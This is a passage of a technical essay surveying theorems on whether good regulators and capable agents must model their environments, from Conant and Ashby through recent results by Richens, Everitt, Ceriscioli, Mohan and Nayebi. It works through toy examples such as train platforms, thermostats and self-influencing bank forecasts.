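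Charlie Steiner raised a more substantial problem. An agent that always respects its past choices may come to look as if it had complete preferences, because each arbitrary choice limits the later ones. Thornley answered that we can't infer anything from behaviour until we have said what the preferences are about. An agent that keeps paying to swap vanilla for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla is wasting money if it cares about flavours, but not if it enjoys the sequence of trades. Other readers disagreed about the resources the policy requires. The agent has to remember past options, which uses resources, but so does working out a complete set of preferences.

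*Let's look for coherence theorems* (2023) attempted a precise statement of the missing theorem and gave a counterexample. A player may refuse to play or name a whole number. She loses if it matches a hidden number and wins otherwise. Refusing isn't dominated, because any number she named might be the hidden one, but it doesn't maximise expected utility. However she spreads her probabilities over the infinitely many numbers, some number is unlikely enough to be the hidden one that naming it is worth the risk, no matter how bad losing would be. With only ten numbers, refusing could be the best choice for someone who minded losing more than nine times as much as she valued winning. One reader replied that the definition of dominance was too strict, since a player who refuses every good bet is surely missing out on gains.

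All of this would hold even if acts never changed the odds, as with the hidden number, which is the same whatever the player does. The influence problem would also remain if every agent had complete preferences, as the buyer of the boxes does. So someone who defends the alignment claim needs a separate answer to each objection.

They do share one point of dispute, over whether a choice should depend only on what can still happen. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, whose 2022 book uses money pumps to defend all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, assumes that it should, and this lets him build a pump that does force an agent with gaps to lose. The woman with the album rejects that assumption, since she keeps the album because of an egg and a dollar she can no longer have. So does the buyer who on Tuesday follows the plan he would have made on Monday. Oesterheld and Conitzer object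 that, under the buyer's approach, having faced a trivial decision earlier could change what he ought to do about the boxes. If he had been choosing whether to eat a peppermint before the seller made her prediction, his plan would date from a time when he could still influence her.

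## Must a good regulator model a system that it changes?

Theorems about choice concern only what an agent does, but a much-cited theorem about control seems to extend to what goes on inside it. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded that controlling a complex system requires building a model of it, and that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites the theorem as a reason why a decision-maker needs a good model of the environment it manipulates. It also warns about feedback loops, in which a decision reinforces outcomes that nobody wanted. But Conant and Ashby's proof fixes how often each state of the system occurs before comparing regulators, so it leaves out an important kind of feedback, in which the regulator's actions change those frequencies.

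### The theorem and its proof

In Conant and Ashby's set-up, a regulator observes the state S of a system and takes an action R. The state and the action together determine an outcome Z. Regulation is successful if the outcome is as predictable as possible, which they measure by its entropy:

H(Z) = the sum over outcomes z of p(z) × log₂(1/p(z)).

Entropy is zero bits if the outcome is certain, one bit if two outcomes are equally likely, and two bits if four are. Low entropy doesn't mean that the outcome is good. If a thermostat always kept a room at 60 °C, the entropy of the room's temperature would be zero.

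Suppose a signaller assigns trains to two platforms and wants the choice of platform to be as predictable as possible, so that staff know where to wait. Forty percent of the trains can use only platform 1, 20 percent can use only platform 2, and the other 40 percent can use either. If she sends all the flexible trains to platform 1, it gets 80 percent of the traffic and the entropy is 0.72 bits. If she sends them all to platform 2, it gets 60 percent and the entropy is 0.97 bits.

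The theorem is that among the regulators with the lowest possible entropy, the simplest always take the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby use "simplest" to mean that the regulator doesn't randomise needlessly.

To prove this, suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes takes one that leads to z₂. Shifting a little probability towards the action whose outcome is more common overall makes the distribution of outcomes more uneven, which lowers its entropy. The regulator therefore wasn't optimal. So an optimal regulator can randomise only between actions that lead to the same outcome, and it would do equally well by always taking one of them.

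For example, a signaller who sends half of the flexible trains to each platform gets a 60–40 split. Each further train she moves to platform 1 makes the split more uneven, until she is sending all the flexible trains there.

Conant and Ashby state that they hold p(S), the distribution of system states, fixed. Their proof needs this because it lowers the entropy of outcomes by shifting probability from one outcome to a more likely one, and the shift must not change the probability of any other outcome. If the shift also changed how often each system state occurs, the entropy could rise.

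### When the states depend on the regulator

Conant and Ashby considered a p(S) that changes. If it changes slowly, they wrote, the theorem "holds over any period throughout which p(S) is essentially constant", and the regulator can adjust its rule as the statistics drift. This is reasonable if the changes come from outside, like the snow in their airport example. On any given day, the weather is the same however the airport is run. But if p(S) depends on the regulator, each candidate regulator has a different p(S), even over a short period.

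Suppose the train companies watch what the signaller does. If she sends more than 70 percent of the flexible trains to platform 1, they find it crowded and change their fleets, so that only 20 percent of trains have to use platform 1 and 40 percent have to use platform 2.

| Share of flexible trains sent to platform 1 | Entropy if the companies don't react | Entropy after they react |
|---|---|---|
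| 0% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 70% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 0.72 | 0.97 |

Her best policy is now to send each flexible train to platform 1 with probability 0.7. The theorem's conclusion is false here because the best regulator randomises between actions with different outcomes, and every rule that sends all flexible trains to the same platform does worse. If she raised this probability slightly, as in the proof, she would cross the companies' limit and the entropy would rise.

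Adjusting the rule to the latest statistics doesn't solve the problem either. Say she starts by sending all the flexible trains to platform 1. Once the companies have reacted, she estimates from her records that platform 2 would give an entropy of 0.72, so she switches. The companies then change their fleets back, and platform 1 looks better again. She always expects 0.72 and gets 0.97, and the cycle repeats endlessly, as it does for the retrained forecaster in version C of the bank example.

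### Control without information

A regulator's influence can also leave the theorem true but trivial. Suppose a system is in state 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the outcome is its next state. Without intervention, the state doesn't change, so the outcome has one bit of entropy. Suppose the regulator can also set the next state to 0, regardless of the current state. A regulator that always does this reduces the entropy to zero, so it is optimal.

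Its action is a function of the state, as the theorem requires, but the function is constant. Anyone who watched this regulator would learn nothing about the state, and the regulator itself has no need to look. (A regulator that pins only when the state is 1 is also optimal. By Conant and Ashby's standard it is just as simple, since neither of the two randomises.)

If the process repeats, the regulator also determines the p(S) it faces. A regulator that does nothing keeps facing 0 and 1 with equal chance, while one that pins the system finds it in state 0 every time after the first. Pinning makes the system easy to predict, much as a forecaster makes events predictable by steering them towards her forecast, so the regulator has little left to learn about it.

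Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, worked out when control does require information. In their theorem, a controller's action C changes the state X of a system, and the goal is to reduce the entropy of that state. They prove that

reduction with observation ≤ best reduction without observation + I(X; C).

The last term is the mutual information between the state and the action, which is the number of bits you can learn about the state from the action alone. So each bit of this information lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

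Their example is the two-state system with different actions: the controller can leave the state alone or flip it. If it acts without looking, it can't reduce the entropy at all. If it observes the state and flips only when it finds a 1, the entropy falls from one bit to zero, and this takes exactly one bit of information. With the pinning action, a controller can remove the whole bit of entropy without observing anything. (The longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, explains that the term for control without observation has to be the best reduction from any starting distribution. Once a controller has observed something, it is acting on a different distribution from the original one.)

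*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* compares ear plugs, which block sound without measuring it, with noise-cancelling headphones, which have to measure the incoming sound to produce the opposite wave. So good control is evidence that a controller has information only if the control is better than any controller could achieve without observing anything. Even then, the information may fall well short of a model. Information may also be useless, as when a controller observes everything and then does the wrong thing.

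Touchette and Lloyd's theorem allows actions to change the state, but it fixes the distribution of starting states and the effect of each action in each state. It therefore covers the pinned system, but not the case where train companies change the mix of trains in response to the signaller's policy.

### What counts as a model?

The best-known criticisms of Conant and Ashby's theorem don't concern the regulator's influence on the system. When the companies don't react, the signaller's best rule is a function from types of train to platforms, but few people would call that function a model of the railway. Conant and Ashby's title refers to every good regulator, but their proof covers only those that don't randomise needlessly. The mathematician John Baez and the alignment researcher John Wentworth both pointed out this gap before Virgo, Biehl and colleagues noted it in *A "Good Regulator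 Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025). *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) finds the theorem of little use for neural networks, partly because its premises are very unlikely to hold in practice.

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) adds that a regulator that just copied the state to its output would count as a model of the system. The original proof also assumes that the regulator sees the state perfectly, so it never has to infer anything.

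Wentworth first repairs the theorem by giving the regulator some data X instead of the state S itself, and requiring it to maximise expected utility. If two observations imply the same probabilities for S, the same action is best after both. So an optimal regulator that doesn't vary its actions needlessly behaves as if it calculated the probability of each state given X, and then used only those probabilities. But this describes only its behaviour, and a regulator that looked up its actions in a long table could behave the same way without calculating any probabilities.

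His stronger theorem does concern what is inside the regulator, because it limits the regulator's memory. Suppose a night nurse examines a patient who has one of two illnesses, then leaves a note for the day nurse. The day nurse will choose a treatment after learning how risky each one is, but she won't be able to repeat the examination. If the risks were known in advance, the note could just name a treatment. But the risks could turn out to be anything, so she might need to know whether the chance of the first illness is above 10, 35, or 80 percent. The shortest note that always leads to the best decision gives only the probability of the first illness.

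The theorem has four conditions:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- It receives data at two different times and has to remember something about the earlier data.
- It stores as little information as it can.
- The later data can present it with many different decision problems. For any two different sets of probabilities over the system's states, at least one of these problems must have different best choices.

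Under these conditions, what the regulator remembers is equivalent to the probabilities of the states given the earlier data. If it stored the same thing for two different sets of probabilities, it would choose wrongly in some problem. If it stored different things for the same set, it would be using more memory than it needs. (Later theorems about capable agents also rely on a wide range of tasks to show that an agent must have a model.)

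Wentworth's proofs still assume that the regulator doesn't influence the state. He writes that there is "no decision-theoretic funny business" in the set-up, so he can find the best action for each observation separately. This requires that the regulator's policy not affect the probability of each state given the data.

Suppose instead that S is whether a bank is in danger and X is its published accounts. Banks take more risks if they know that the regulator rescues any bank with accounts like theirs. The chance of danger given the accounts then depends on the rescue policy, so the regulator has no single probability to remember. It could instead remember the probabilities of hypotheses about how banks respond, as the student in the exam example can use hypotheses about what studying would lead to. But it may still be unable to choose the best action for each set of accounts separately, because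 a promise to rescue banks with one kind of accounts may change how many banks have that kind.

Wentworth wasn't sure whether his first repair also worked for entropy. When the aim is to minimise entropy, the best action after one observation depends on what happens after the others. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a 2025 post, shows that the repair works. If a regulator randomises between two actions after some observation, the distribution of outcomes is a mixture of the distributions that each action would produce alone. The entropy of the mixture is at least the average of the two entropies, and is strictly higher if the distributions differ. So at least one of the two actions, taken every time, does at least as well as randomising.

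Outcomes can be partly random in this proof, but the state depends only on the observed data and noise, so p(S) is fixed here too. The post acknowledges that the resulting function may be constant. One reader objected that the outcome has no effect on the system, and that an ordinary thermostat regulates a room without modelling anything. The reply was that the set-up is a toy model meant for studying optimisation, not for improving thermostats.

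### A loop between agent and environment

Virgo and colleagues model the agent and its environment as a deterministic loop in which each keeps changing the other. At each step, the agent acts according to its internal state. The environment changes in response and produces a sensor reading, which the agent uses to update its state.

An observer then chooses a good set, the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. A set of combinations is forward-closed if the agent and environment cannot leave it once they are in it. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a nonempty forward-closed set. A good regulator may therefore succeed from some starting points and fail from others.

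Take a thermostat whose only internal states are "on" and "off". The room warms by one degree per step when the heating is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The thermostat switches off when it reads 21 degrees and on when it reads 19. If the good set is every combination with a temperature from 19 to 21, the thermostat and the room can go round this loop forever:

| Thermostat | Room temperature | Next reading | Thermostat's next state |
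|---|---|---|---|
| On | 19 | 20 | On |
| On | 20 | 21 | Off |
| Off | 21 | 20 | Off |
| Off | 20 | 19 | On |

These four combinations form a forward-closed set in which "on" occurs only with 19 or 20 degrees and "off" only with 20 or 21. An observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21.

These beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. When the thermostat is on and reads 21, it switches to "off", and the belief that goes with "off" allows for 21 degrees. In general, the new belief must include every environment state compatible with the old belief, the action and the reading. It may include others, because the agent is allowed to forget. The thermostat does forget, since its "off" belief also allows for 20 degrees, which the reading of 21 ruled out.

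Virgo and colleagues prove that a set of combinations is forward-closed exactly when the beliefs read off from it in this way are consistent. So an observer can interpret every good regulator as having beliefs about its environment that imply it is succeeding and that are accurate as long as it starts inside the set.

The proof contains no p(S), and the agent can affect its environment to any degree. The proof also doesn't compare the agent with other regulators, so nothing has to stay fixed as the regulator varies. If an environment has already adapted to an agent's habits, the theorem applies to the adapted environment.

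The drawback is that the model may be trivial. The regulator that always pins the state at 0 needs only one internal state, and its belief that the system is in state 0 never changes. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which holds a door open without sensing or remembering anything. The theorem covers it too, but they don't think this is a good reason to treat a doorstop as an agent with beliefs. At the other extreme, a detective questions witnesses and rules out suspects, and her beliefs depend on what she has found. Because the model can be trivial, they reject Conant and Ashby's advice that every design should start with a model.

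The model also depends on the observer, who decides where the agent ends and its environment begins, what counts as success, and which forward-closed set to use. Different choices lead to different beliefs for the same machine. The result applies only to systems without randomness, and Virgo and colleagues say it isn't obvious how to extend it.

### Copying the weather

The internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in the 1970s, is a more precise result from control engineering. It concerns controllers that bring an error to zero, such as the gap between a room's actual and desired temperature. Under the principle, such a controller must contain a copy of whatever generates the disturbances or changing targets that cause the error. *The Internal Model Principle* says of one popular statement of the principle that "every word needs a footnote".

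Suppose a room needs a steady 3 kilowatts of heat to stay at 20 degrees in cold weather. A controller that supplies heat in proportion to the error supplies none when the error is zero, so the room settles slightly below 20 degrees. An integrator, which adds up past errors, solves this because its output can stay at 3 kilowatts after the error has disappeared. The integrator can produce a constant signal by itself, and in this sense it copies the constant cold outside. For a disturbance that rises and falls in a regular wave, the controller needs an oscillator instead.

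The principle explicitly assumes that the source of the disturbances doesn't respond to the controller. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) describes this source as autonomous. The controller must therefore copy the part of the world that it can't influence. It needs no copy of the room, which does respond to it, although its designer must know enough about the room to keep the system stable. If a disturbance did respond to the controller, an engineer would have to treat it like the room, and the principle would no longer require a copy of it.

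The conclusion is most precise for linear systems, and it depends on requiring zero error. The on/off thermostat has no integrator, so the temperature keeps cycling. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* adds that a controller needs to model a signal only to the extent that the signal affects the error.

Ruffini looks for a more general principle by measuring how much a regulator simplifies what happens. Let Δ be the number of bits by which the regulator reduces the length of the shortest computer program that could produce the record of outcomes. Let M be the number of bits by which knowing the regulator shortens the description of the world. Ruffini proves that the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator, given the outcomes, is at most a constant times 2^(M−Δ). This bound allows the world to respond to the regulator's output in any way that a computer could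 simulate. Ruffini concludes that if a regulator greatly simplifies the outcomes, it very probably contains information about the world.

The pinned system is a counterexample to this conclusion. Suppose it produces 1,000 random binary digits when left alone, and 1,000 zeros when a regulator always pins it. Δ is then close to 1,000 bits. But "always pin" is a very short program, so it can contain only a few bits of information about anything. The inequality correctly gives this pair a tiny probability because it is based only on the 1,000 zeros, which a much simpler world could also have produced. Someone who has also seen the random digits knows that the world is complicated, so every remaining explanation needs about 1,000 bits or more. One of the shortest is a complicated world with a regulator that always pins, which involves no model.

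## Must a capable agent have a model of a world it acts on?

A regulator that always keeps a system in one state needs no model of it, but would probably fail if someone changed how the system worked or wanted a different result. Several theorems since 2024 build on this point by considering agents that do well in many altered environments or at many goals. They prove that an observer who knew all of such an agent's choices could work out from them how its environment behaves. In that sense the agent has a model of the environment, whatever its internal design.

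The proofs all work by comparing an uncertain event with known odds and finding the point where the agent's choice switches. Suppose a competent agent would rather bet on rain than on a lottery with a 60 percent chance of winning, but prefers a lottery with a 70 percent chance. The chance of rain is then probably between 60 and 70 percent. This works only if betting on rain doesn't affect the rain. Savage's way of inferring beliefs from bets failed for the investor whose public bets frightened depositors, and each of the newer theorems needs some protection against the same problem.

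### Decisions that leave the environment alone

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, consider an agent that makes a single decision to maximise a known utility. They describe its environment as a causal Bayesian network, which is a set of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of its direct causes.

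The agent has to cope with shifts, which are changes in how some of the variables behave. A local intervention changes a variable's value by a rule that doesn't depend on the other variables. It might swap "yes" and "no", or force the variable to a fixed value, as when someone jams a barometer's needle. A mixture applies one of several local interventions at random, with known probabilities. The agent knows which shift has occurred but can't practise in the new conditions.

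Their Assumption 1 is that the task is unmediated:

Desc_D ∩ Anc_U = ∅.

Desc_D is everything the decision affects, and Anc_U is everything that affects the utility. The condition is that nothing belongs to both sets, so the decision can affect the utility only directly. Guessing tomorrow's weather for a prize meets this condition because the guess affects the prize but not the weather. Watering a lawn to keep it green does not meet it, because the watering affects the utility by changing the lawn.

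The theorem also requires that some shift would change the best decision. For almost all such tasks, the agent's best decisions under every mixture of local interventions determine the arrows and probabilities of the whole network upstream of the utility.

Suppose an agent reads a barometer, predicts whether a storm is coming, and earns 1 if it is right. Past records show that low readings and storms go together, but not which causes the other. A researcher asks what the agent would predict if someone had jammed the needle on "low". An agent that understands barometers would ignore the needle and go by how common storms are, whereas one that believed low readings caused storms would predict a storm and usually be wrong.

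To find out how common storms are, the researcher adds a second change. With probability 1 − q something forces a storm, and with probability q the weather takes its normal course. If storms normally have a 20 percent chance, the overall chance is 1 − 0.8q. The agent should predict a storm when q is below 0.625 and no storm when q is above it. If the researcher sees the prediction switch at 0.625, she can calculate the 20 percent. If she jams the needle on "high" instead and the switch stays at 0.625, the needle doesn't affect storms.

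*Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* explains why such questions eventually cover the whole network. To do well under all these shifts, the agent must know how the direct causes of its utility work, then how the causes of those causes work, and so on upstream.

The words "almost all" exclude some finely balanced cases. For example, a variable that changes only the spread of the utility, and never its average, does not affect the best decision, so we cannot learn anything about it from the agent's decisions.

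Richens and Everitt allow for agents that make mistakes. If the agent's regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities are at most proportional to it, although weak causal links may be undetectable. They also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can keep its regret low under these shifts.

One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. She has to sort them by risk without first experimenting on them. The theorem implies that if she can do this well under a wide enough range of changes, she must know roughly how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases are related. But she only rates the patients. If the hospital uses her ratings to decide whom to treat, the ratings affect who survives, and the task is no longer unmediated.

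Richens and Everitt expected their results to extend to such tasks, because Assumption 1 "does not play a major role beyond simplifying the proofs". But Ceriscioli (2026) argues in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* that the assumption limits the theorem to a very narrow set of tasks, since many real AI systems work by changing their environment.

### A forecaster who can start a run

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extend the result in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proving that agents that adapt to distribution shifts must have learned a causal model even when their decisions affect the environment. An earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), gives an algorithm for recovering the model and works through a small example.

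The example uses abstract yes-or-no variables, but its numbers suit a bank. A forecaster publishes either "survive" or "fail", and earns 1 if the forecast is right. The forecast affects whether depositors run. The bank fails 30 percent of the time if there is no run and 90 percent of the time if there is one. A researcher knows neither figure, nor even whether runs matter, and tries to find out from the forecaster's choices:

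1. She asks what it would publish if something prevented a run. It chooses "survive", because the bank would then survive 70 percent of the time.
2. She mixes this with a shift that makes failure certain. With probability q there is no run, and with probability 1 − q the bank is bound to fail. The overall chance of survival is 0.7q.
3. She varies q and finds that the forecaster switches at q = 5/7. Both forecasts must be equally good there, so the bank's chance of surviving without a run is 0.5 ÷ 5/7 = 0.7.
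4. She repeats this with a forced run, mixed with a shift that makes survival certain. The switch comes at q = 5/9, so the chance of failure after a run is 0.5 ÷ 5/9 = 0.9.
5. The bank's chance of survival is 70 percent without a run and 10 percent with one, so runs do affect survival.

The method works here because the forecast can affect whether the bank fails only by causing or preventing a run, and each question fixes whether there is a run. The forecaster is therefore answering questions about a world in which it has no influence.

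The algorithm doesn't recover how the forecast affects runs. In the workshop paper, Ceriscioli and Mohan assume that the researcher already knows the decision's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects, as well as the probability tables of the direct effects. In the bank example, she must know from the start how likely depositors are to run after each forecast, which is what a public forecaster most needs to understand.

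No cleverer algorithm could recover the reaction from these choices. The table shows three possible groups of depositors, with the same bank as before.

| How depositors react | Chance of a run after "survive" | Chance of a run after "fail" | Chance that "survive" is right | Chance that "fail" is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They follow the forecast | 20% | 80% | 58% | 78% |
| They ignore it | 50% | 50% | 40% | 60% |
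| They do the opposite | 80% | 20% | 22% | 42% |

"Fail" is the better forecast in every row, by 20 percentage points. If a shift prevented half of all runs, "survive" would be better in every row, by 10 points. The rows agree under every other mixture of local interventions too. Under any such mixture, the bank's chance of failure is α + βr, where r is the original chance of a run and α and β don't depend on the forecast. The advantage of "fail" over "survive" is then

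2α − 1 + β(r after "fail" + r after "survive").

The two chances of a run add up to 100 percent in all three rows, so the advantage is always the same. A perfect forecaster would therefore publish the same forecasts whether they frightened depositors, reassured them or had no effect, and an observer couldn't tell from its choices whether it knew which was true. Assumption 1 therefore does more than simplify the proofs, because without it an agent can adapt perfectly to every shift of this kind and still not reveal a model of its own influence.

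The exam student's method of redefining the states doesn't help much. The researcher could treat the depositor's type as the unknown variable, and the task would then be unmediated, since the forecast doesn't change which type is reading it. But the utility of each forecast would depend on how each type reacts, and Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes that the researcher knows the utility function. She would therefore already have to know how each type behaves, and could discover only how common each type is.

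In the final paper, Ceriscioli and Mohan identify conditions under which a single adaptable agent is enough to recover the full causal model. Ceriscioli adds that what a researcher can recover depends on what that researcher already knows. The bank example shows that the conditions must include some information besides the agent's best decisions, such as how the depositors react.

A different goal could supply this information. If the forecaster wanted the bank to survive and incurred a small known penalty for publishing "fail", its choices would depend on the difference between the two chances of a run instead of their sum. A researcher who knew the sum and the difference could work out both chances.

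The workshop paper also covers environments with several decision-makers, but while the researcher questions one of them, the others follow fixed policies. For tasks that unfold over time, the basic method assumes constant transition probabilities. In the paper's example of how this can go wrong, a researcher who studied a farm's irrigation system over two days in the rainy season would conclude that irrigation doesn't affect soil moisture, which is false in the dry season.

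The algorithm isn't practical yet. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ceriscioli said in an interview for AIhub's *Causal models for decision systems* (2026) that it mainly serves a theoretical purpose.

### Agents with many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) vary the agent's goals instead of its environment. The environment is a Markov decision process without a reward. The agent sees the state and receives a goal, such as reaching one state and then another. A goal's depth is the number of such steps it contains. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 succeeds at least 90 percent as often as the best possible agent on every goal up to some maximum depth.

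The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose that pressing a button sometimes turns on a light, and the agent must press it 50 times. With its first action, such as a step to the left or right, the agent commits to the light coming on either at most k times or more than k times. It achieves the goal if the result it chose occurs.

If the light comes on half the time, "more than 24" has a 56 percent chance and "at most 24" has a 44 percent chance. For k = 25, the chances are reversed. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must choose the better option both times, because 44 is less than 90 percent of 56. Someone who saw its choice switch between 24 and 25 could infer that the light comes on about half the time, without seeing the button.

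The theorem gives a general guarantee. If P is the true probability of moving from one state to another after some action, n is the maximum depth and δ is the failure rate, then an observer can estimate P from the agent's policy with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

| True probability P | Maximum depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.1 | 0.105 |
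| 0.5 | 5,001 | 0.1 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 451 | 0.9 | 0.105 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 0.1 | 0.021 |

The error becomes ten times smaller if the agent can handle goals about a hundred times as deep. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must have an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. But the last row shows that an agent can ignore rare events, such as bank runs. If an event happens 1 percent of the time, an agent with an error of 0.021 could behave as if it never happens.

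An agent with only one-step goals need not encode any of these probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is optimal, its policy puts no limit on any single transition probability. For example, if every action had the same effects, every choice would be optimal, whatever those effects were. So the agent's choices may show that pressing the button is at least as likely to turn on the light as pulling a lever, but either probability could be anywhere between 0 and 1.

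The adaptable agents of Richens and Everitt also make only one decision, but their choices reveal probabilities because the researcher can mix shifts in known proportions. This gives her a scale for measuring the agent's choices. In the either-or goals, the scale is the number of successes out of 50.

This theorem allows the agent to affect its environment, since the probabilities the theorem recovers describe the effects of the agent's own actions. Suppose the agent can publish the forecast "fail", and the state includes whether there is a bank run. An agent that could achieve a wide enough range of goals in this world would have to encode how each forecast changes the chance of a run. Ceriscioli and Mohan's workshop paper had to take this information as given.

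The environment must still be finite, and the agent must see its complete state. It must also be possible to get from any state to any other, so that the agent can try the same action repeatedly. This last condition excludes a world with one bank that can fail permanently, although a world in which new banks replace failed ones might qualify.

The environment must also be stationary, meaning that its transition probabilities don't change over time. If depositors stop believing the forecaster after a few false alarms, "fail" no longer has the same effect. The state can include the depositors' trust, but the agent must then be able to observe that trust and regain it after losing it.

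An agent that can pursue new goals may know less than one that can adapt to new environments. Suppose rain and a wet road always appear in the same time step. The transition probabilities show that they occur together, but not which causes the other. An agent can plan well without knowing this, as long as nobody interferes with the rain or the road separately.

Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. A simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The method may therefore work under weaker conditions than the theorem assumes, at least in a small environment.

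Here, an agent has a model only in the sense that its policy contains information about the world, which an observer with unlimited time could extract by querying the policy on enough goals. Richens and colleagues don't claim that the agent uses the model to plan.

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) measures how much an agent's policy reveals about its environment if the agent has only one goal. In an environment with n states and m actions, there are mⁿ policies that always take the same action in the same state. If an observer starts with no idea of the transition probabilities, each of these policies is equally likely to be the best one for a given reward, so learning which one is best provides n × log₂(m) bits of information about the environment. With 10 states and 4 actions, this is 20 bits. A full description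 of that environment takes 360 separate probabilities, so the best policy for a single goal reveals very little of it. The transition probabilities are fixed here too.

### Bets that nobody else can see

The results for many goals require an agent that performs well on every goal the proof uses, never randomises, and sees the whole environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes all three requirements. The agent need only perform well on average, may choose at random, and may see only part of the environment.

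Nayebi tests the agent with bets. Each test consists of a sequence of actions and an event that may follow. For example, the actions might be restarting the pump and waiting an hour, and the event might be that the pressure is then normal. The agent bets for or against the event, the actions take place, and the agent succeeds if its bet was right.

We learn more about what an agent knows from a bet when the odds are uneven. If an event has an 80 percent chance, the right bet wins 80 percent of the time and the wrong one 20 percent. An agent that makes the wrong bet with probability w then wins 0.8 − 0.6w of the time. Nayebi measures regret as the shortfall from the best possible result, divided by that result, so the agent's regret is 0.6w/0.8, or 0.75w. An agent with an average regret of 5 percent can therefore make the wrong bet only about 7 percent of the time. If the event is close to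 a coin toss, a wrong bet barely lowers the agent's chance of winning, so it can have low regret without knowing which side is more likely.

The same reasoning shows when an agent needs a memory. Suppose a pump's gauge reads the same today whether or not the pump leaked last week. The chance of normal pressure after a restart is 20 percent if it leaked and 80 percent if it didn't. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the two cases must bet the same way in both, so its average regret over them is 37.5 percent however it bets. An agent with lower average regret over these cases must remember something about the leak. Richens and colleagues had left open what agents must know when they can't see everything.

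Simple bets don't reveal exact probabilities, because an agent should bet on an event whether its chance is 60 or 90 percent. Nayebi proves that an observer can't generally recover the probabilities from such bets, even if the agent always bets correctly. The observer can instead estimate them by offering the agent a choice between the event and a lottery with known odds. For example, suppose there are ten lotteries, with chances of winning of 5, 15, 25 percent and so on up to 95. If the event has a 73 percent chance, a perfect agent prefers it to the first seven lotteries, so the observer's estimate is 7/10. If the agent is perfect, this estimate is never off by more than five percentage points.

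The agent must be able to place its bets without disturbing the environment. In the version with partial observation, Nayebi has the agent bet using a report bit, a two-valued signal that "does not affect environment dynamics". The environment responds only to the sequence of actions, which is the same for both bets. Nayebi argues that this loses no generality, because any agent could commit internally to one of two plans before acting, and the commitment wouldn't affect the environment.

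This is reasonable for a pump and for any commitment that stays private, where the report bit is what Grunberg and Modigliani call a private prediction. But many systems make predictions for people to read. If depositors can see the bit, failure has a chance p₁ if the agent bets on failure and p₀ if it bets on survival, instead of a single chance p. A bet on failure wins with probability p₁ and a bet on survival with probability 1 − p₀, so failure is the better bet when p₁ + p₀ is greater than 1. As with the published forecasts of "survive" and "fail", the choice shows only whether the average of the two chances is above one half.

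In version A of the bank example, depositors read a bet on failure as a forecast of 1. That bet makes the chance of failure 80 percent, and a bet on survival makes it 20 percent, so either bet wins 80 percent of the time. In version B, a bet on failure makes the chance of failure 10 percent and a bet on survival makes it 90 percent, so either bet wins 10 percent of the time. An agent that understands depositors perfectly has no reason to prefer either bet in either version, so an observer can't tell from its bets whether its forecasts are self-fulfilling or self-defeating.

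Lotteries do better, even if the bets are public. In version A, an agent that can either bet publicly on failure or take a lottery switches to the lottery when the chance of winning it reaches 80 percent, which is the correct chance of failure after a public bet on failure. If the agent can instead bet publicly on survival or take a lottery, it also switches at 80 percent, so the chance of failure after a public bet on survival is 20 percent. The observer has then recovered the influence of both bets. She is wrong only if she treats either figure as the chance of failure when nobody bets.

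A simpler solution is to treat the public statement as one of the actions in the test and keep the bet private. The test becomes "publish a forecast of failure, and see whether the bank fails", and the agent bets on the result through a channel that depositors can't see. Nayebi's theorems then apply, and a competent agent must encode the effects of its announcements. This would fail if people could read the agent's internal commitment, or predict it well enough to react to it.

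Nayebi stresses that an agent only has to represent what its tests require. An agent that is never tested on the effects of its own announcements can have low regret without knowing those effects. This is more likely under a limit on average regret than under a limit on the failure rate for every goal, because an agent can do badly on a few rare tests and still have low average regret.

### Influence through actions but not through policy

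Together, the theorems cover much more influence than Conant and Ashby's did, but each one still holds something fixed.

| Theorem | What the agent may affect | What the proof holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Richens and Everitt | Its utility, but only directly | The environment, apart from the shifts that the agent knows about |
| Ceriscioli and Mohan's workshop version | Variables in the environment | The direct effects of the decision, which the researcher must already know, and other agents' policies |
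| Richens and colleagues | The state of the environment, through actions | The chance of each next state, given the current state and the action |
| Nayebi | The state of the environment, through actions | The same chances, whatever the agent reports |

An agent's influence on its environment through its actions is therefore no longer an obstacle. If the agent pursues many goals, the theorem even recovers this influence, provided that the environment's responses to each action stay the same.

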